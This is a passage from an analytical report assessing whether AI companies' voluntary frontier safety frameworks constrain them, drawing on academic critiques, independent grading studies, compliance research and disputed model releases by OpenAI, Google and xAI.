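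It is uncertain whether any federal law will pass. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and dismissed the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December. Unless it acts within weeks or a court intervenes, the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and OpenAI will have to follow its framework in New York too.

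## Whether voluntary frameworks constrain companies

California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the threat of a fine is only as constraining as the framework's rules. Several groups of researchers have tried to establish how much those rules constrain developers.

### What the Preparedness Framework guarantees

In the harshest critique, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI could get around every provision of the framework. They use affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what an object lets people do. The theory sorts an object's features by how strongly they steer people. A feature can demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action, and people can get around all of these except a demand or a refusal. For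 example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry.

Coggins and colleagues treated clauses of the framework as features of this kind and asked what each one means for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. One clause lets the chief executive make decisions without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". They coded this clause as allowing the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations, and as a refusal for the advisory group, because the group cannot block such a decision. Their tables contain no other refusals and no demands. They coded even the board's power to reverse a decision as a request, because nothing forces the board to use it.

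They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 types. OpenAI plans to evaluate some of the risks in three of these types and research some in another three. That is a small share, but many of the other types, such as environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, are outside the purpose of a frontier safety framework.

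Coggins and colleagues' main conclusion, that the framework makes no demands, is correct in a strict sense. The chief executive can accept whatever risk remains, and nobody has to approve a release beforehand. But one of their reasons is that the framework is physically only a PDF file. By that standard, no company policy could demand anything, even one that required the board to approve every release. Their coding of the "filibuster" clause is more useful, because it identifies a check that OpenAI could have included and chose to rule out.

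Some of the other codings are doubtful. Coggins and colleagues write that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities. Their reason is that version 2 dropped the terms "low" and "medium", but dropping a label at most allows such a release. They also write that Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, but they rely on an announcement from May 2024, and he left the committee that September. Their tables cover about ten clauses and omit the framework's strictest rule, the duty to halt development of a Critical model.

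Affordance theory also considers the conditions under which people act, including whether others would accept the action as legitimate. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study the political and regulatory setting. That setting may matter more than the framework's wording. The chief executive can overrule the advisory group, but employees can ask to see a summary of its recommendation, and a state attorney general can subpoena it. Their analysis therefore shows that OpenAI could do a great deal without breaking its framework, but does not establish what OpenAI is likely to do.

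### How independent graders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks that companies published under the Seoul commitments on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases like "may consider". The weighted totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

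Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the best rules together would score 75 percent and the median was 20. In risk analysis, the best rules together would score only 39 percent. They suggest that companies could borrow committees, risk officers and audits from banks and airlines today, but that good methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

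For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, whole framework | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Future of Life Institute, framework grade |
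|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No framework | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No framework | No framework | F |

Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they are not fully independent. The institute took its four framework indicators and its evidence from SaferAI, although its own reviewers chose the grades. The rankings also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version, which still contained the promise to pause. The institute's reviewers knew that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave Anthropic the highest grade because its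 framework was the most detailed.

The graders disagree about whether Meta or Google ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while the institute put Google ahead. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues say they counted only what each company had promised in its framework. Meta had described specific threat scenarios and how it would monitor models after release, whereas Google had written that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other graders also counted safety research and published test reports, so a company that does careful work but promises little will score lower with Stelling and colleagues than with the others.

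Evaluators also disagree about how much OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is worth, though they all read the framework as letting leadership overrule it. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for having an advisory committee and 50 percent for that committee's ability to challenge management. Coggins and colleagues gave the group almost no credit because the chief executive can ignore it. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group.

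None of these scores measures constraint directly. Z.ai has no framework, yet its grade is only one step below that of xAI, which has a full one, partly because reviewers gave Z.ai credit for its safety team. A high score can also be easy to earn. G42 came third in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, with 90 percent for its promise of yearly external audits, but it is not among the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to follow their frameworks. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

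Grades also become outdated quickly. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had adopted numerical thresholds, but xAI dropped them six months later. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reasonably advised readers to use the index to compare how companies govern themselves, not to rank their products.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), covers an older set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end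 of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and Apple, which joined last, did worst with 13. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The result for model weights is therefore stronger evidence that companies disclosed little than that they neglected security.

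A high score is also hard to interpret. Several questions cover things a large AI company would probably do anyway, such as doing safety research and rewarding people who report security flaws. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they may have had more staff to do this work and publish the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed their behavior.

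Nobody appears to have done a similar study of the safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are few outside checks on compliance because the frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standard external audits.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. *Silent Revision* (2026), by Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and checks whether the company's own changelog or announcement disclosed each substantive change. Companies clearly identified 36% of these changes, mentioned 34% without explaining what had changed or in which direction, and left out 30%.

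Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. xAI published no account of its four revisions. Anthropic's marked-up copies of its policy show every edit. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for regulators, lists the changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the list.

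Zhu counted a change that was partly stricter and partly looser as a weakening, which raises the share of weakenings. Zhu also gave dropping a minor reporting duty the same weight as dropping a promise to pause. A Claude model from Anthropic did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. Still, 75 percent is high enough that these choices probably do not explain all of it.

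### Missing reports and disputed releases

Many of the documented lapses involve safety reports that came late or never appeared. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the release. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, a similar document. It said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version, and published a longer report in late June. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay. Stelling and colleagues found no promise in Google's framework to publish test results, so the delay apparently broke Google's pledges to governments but not its own safety rules.

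OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had promised to share its test results, and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a report existed. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, which xAI published a month after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds.

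Other cases concern the tests and limits themselves. The Midas Project collected several of them:

- In August 2025, a week after setting its limit of 50 percent on the MASK test for dishonesty, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. This was the coding model that xAI excused from the rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.
- In February 2026, Google released a new version of the "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google said that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had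 been running on the new model all along.
- The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards against misalignment, on the ground that the model could not act alone for long periods. OpenAI has no robust way to measure that ability.

In each case the company accepted the rule but argued that it did not yet apply or did not cover that model. Google said its model was a preview or an update, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough, and xAI said Grok Code Fast 1 was only for coding. Some of these arguments may be right. GPT-4.1, for instance, was less capable than OpenAI's best reasoning models. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the rule applies, and no outside body can settle the question before the release.

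Most of these lapses concern what companies published, and a late report does not mean the tests were poor. Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest exception, because xAI released it even though it exceeded the numerical limit xAI had set for releasing models.

### The main criticisms and the replies

Critics' most basic complaint is that companies set their own safety standards and then judge whether they have met them. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to use by its own staff, and that some of this testing ended only "after some period of broad internal use".

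Self-assessment can distort a company's judgment even when nobody is dishonest. The Midas Project quotes Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy, which he said created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company is poorly placed to answer an uncertain question about itself when a rule attaches severe consequences to one of the answers.

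The policy writer Dean Ball defends the arrangement, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards and that the people who build it should lead. The companies also have the best access to their models and the most experience testing them. That is a good reason to let them help write the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone whether they passed. The Midas Project points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. Companies still prepare their own accounts, but they cannot choose the standards.

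A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise also faces no formal penalty. Even where SB 53 applies, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the Midas Project values OpenAI at $730 billion. California does not appear to have acted publicly on the complaint Forlini reported about missing risk tiers.

Defenders reply that a written rule can make people deal with a problem they would otherwise postpone. It prompts managers to prepare early, as the first proposers hoped, and gives employees something to cite when they argue with their superiors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relayed warnings by staff at both companies, some of whom feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. A worried engineer has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised to stop under certain conditions, especially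 in California, where the law protects employees who report violations. The benefit depends on how specific the promise is, since an employee can hardly show that a company has failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Publication also allows outside scrutiny. Researchers could compare Google's wording with Meta's, and catch xAI exceeding its own limit, only because the companies had published their rules. Outsiders have much less to check when a developer promises nothing, so a list of known lapses can make the more open companies look worse than the others.

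AI developers are less precise about acceptable risk than other dangerous industries. Regulators expect the maker of a large passenger aircraft to show that a catastrophic failure of its systems would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers state no comparable risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study below 25 percent on risk tolerance, and found words like "severe" and "acceptable" used without conditions an outsider could check.

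Part of the gap is understandable because engineers can test aircraft parts thousands of times and draw on decades of flight records, whereas nobody has similar data on AI-assisted pandemics. But for some parts of the score, Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for a clear description in words, such as a scenario that the company would not accept, and a company can write one without that data.

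Competition may be the most serious problem, because a company that keeps a burdensome rule is at a disadvantage against its rivals. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, since investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate rules that reduce their returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. By summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the option of slowing down, but,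 according to the institute, only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

The prediction held for pauses but not for frameworks as a whole. Most of what a framework requires, such as tests, filters, monitoring and tighter security, burdens a company far less than pausing work. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept many of these measures, although some rivals do less. Competition has mainly weakened the promises to pause, which matter most if the other measures fail.

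Finally, a voluntary framework does not constrain a developer that has not adopted one. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 Chinese models it counted. Only nine models had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figures for American companies, so the count cannot show how much difference a framework makes.

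The best answer to this objection is that voluntary frameworks gave legislators a template. California, New York and the EU all built their laws around documents that companies already knew how to write, and a law can also apply to developers that never volunteered. New York's law will apply to any developer with enough revenue whose frontier models people use in the state, wherever the company is based. The drawback is that these laws also leave companies much of their freedom to choose their own thresholds.

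### What would count as evidence of constraint

A framework constrains a company if it makes the company take a burdensome step that it would not otherwise have taken. This test is hard to meet because a company might have taken the same step out of caution without a framework, or might take it only after a scandal.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision was costly, but no capability threshold required it. The training pauses of August 2026 are better evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI, since it required the company to hold back at least some work on a Critical model. But OpenAI had already stopped other training because of the Hugging Face breach, before it rated any model Critical, so it might have paused without the framework.

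Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are a better example. Its policy required them, the company was not responding to a recent disaster, and Anthropic says that the need to comply pushed it to build better filters. But the burden was moderate, and the claim that the policy changed what Anthropic did comes from Anthropic itself.

Some of the evidence against the frameworks also suggests that they constrained companies to some degree. Karnofsky described "enormous" pressure to find a model safe, which implies that finding it unsafe would have had significant consequences. A company also has little reason to remove a rule that never restricts it. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge therefore suggests both that its leaders took the rule seriously and that the rule could not bind the company once following it became burdensome.

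Comparing models just above and just below a threshold could provide better evidence. Suppose that a company delayed six of ten models just above the threshold and five of ten just below it. Most of the delays would then be due to general caution rather than the framework. If it delayed six above the threshold and none below, the framework would probably be the reason. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and the similar GPT-6.2 Sol below High, but comparing them provides little evidence. High in self-improvement requires only security controls, which both models already needed because of their Critical rating in cybersecurity. The comparison would also need scores from an outside tester, since a company could rate a model just below the threshold to avoid a delay.

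Internal records would be more direct evidence. They could show that the company delayed a model's planned release, despite the cost, because the Safety Advisory Group found that the model had crossed a threshold. They could instead show that the chief executive released a model over the group's objections. Companies rarely publish such records, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal some of them, because each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial.
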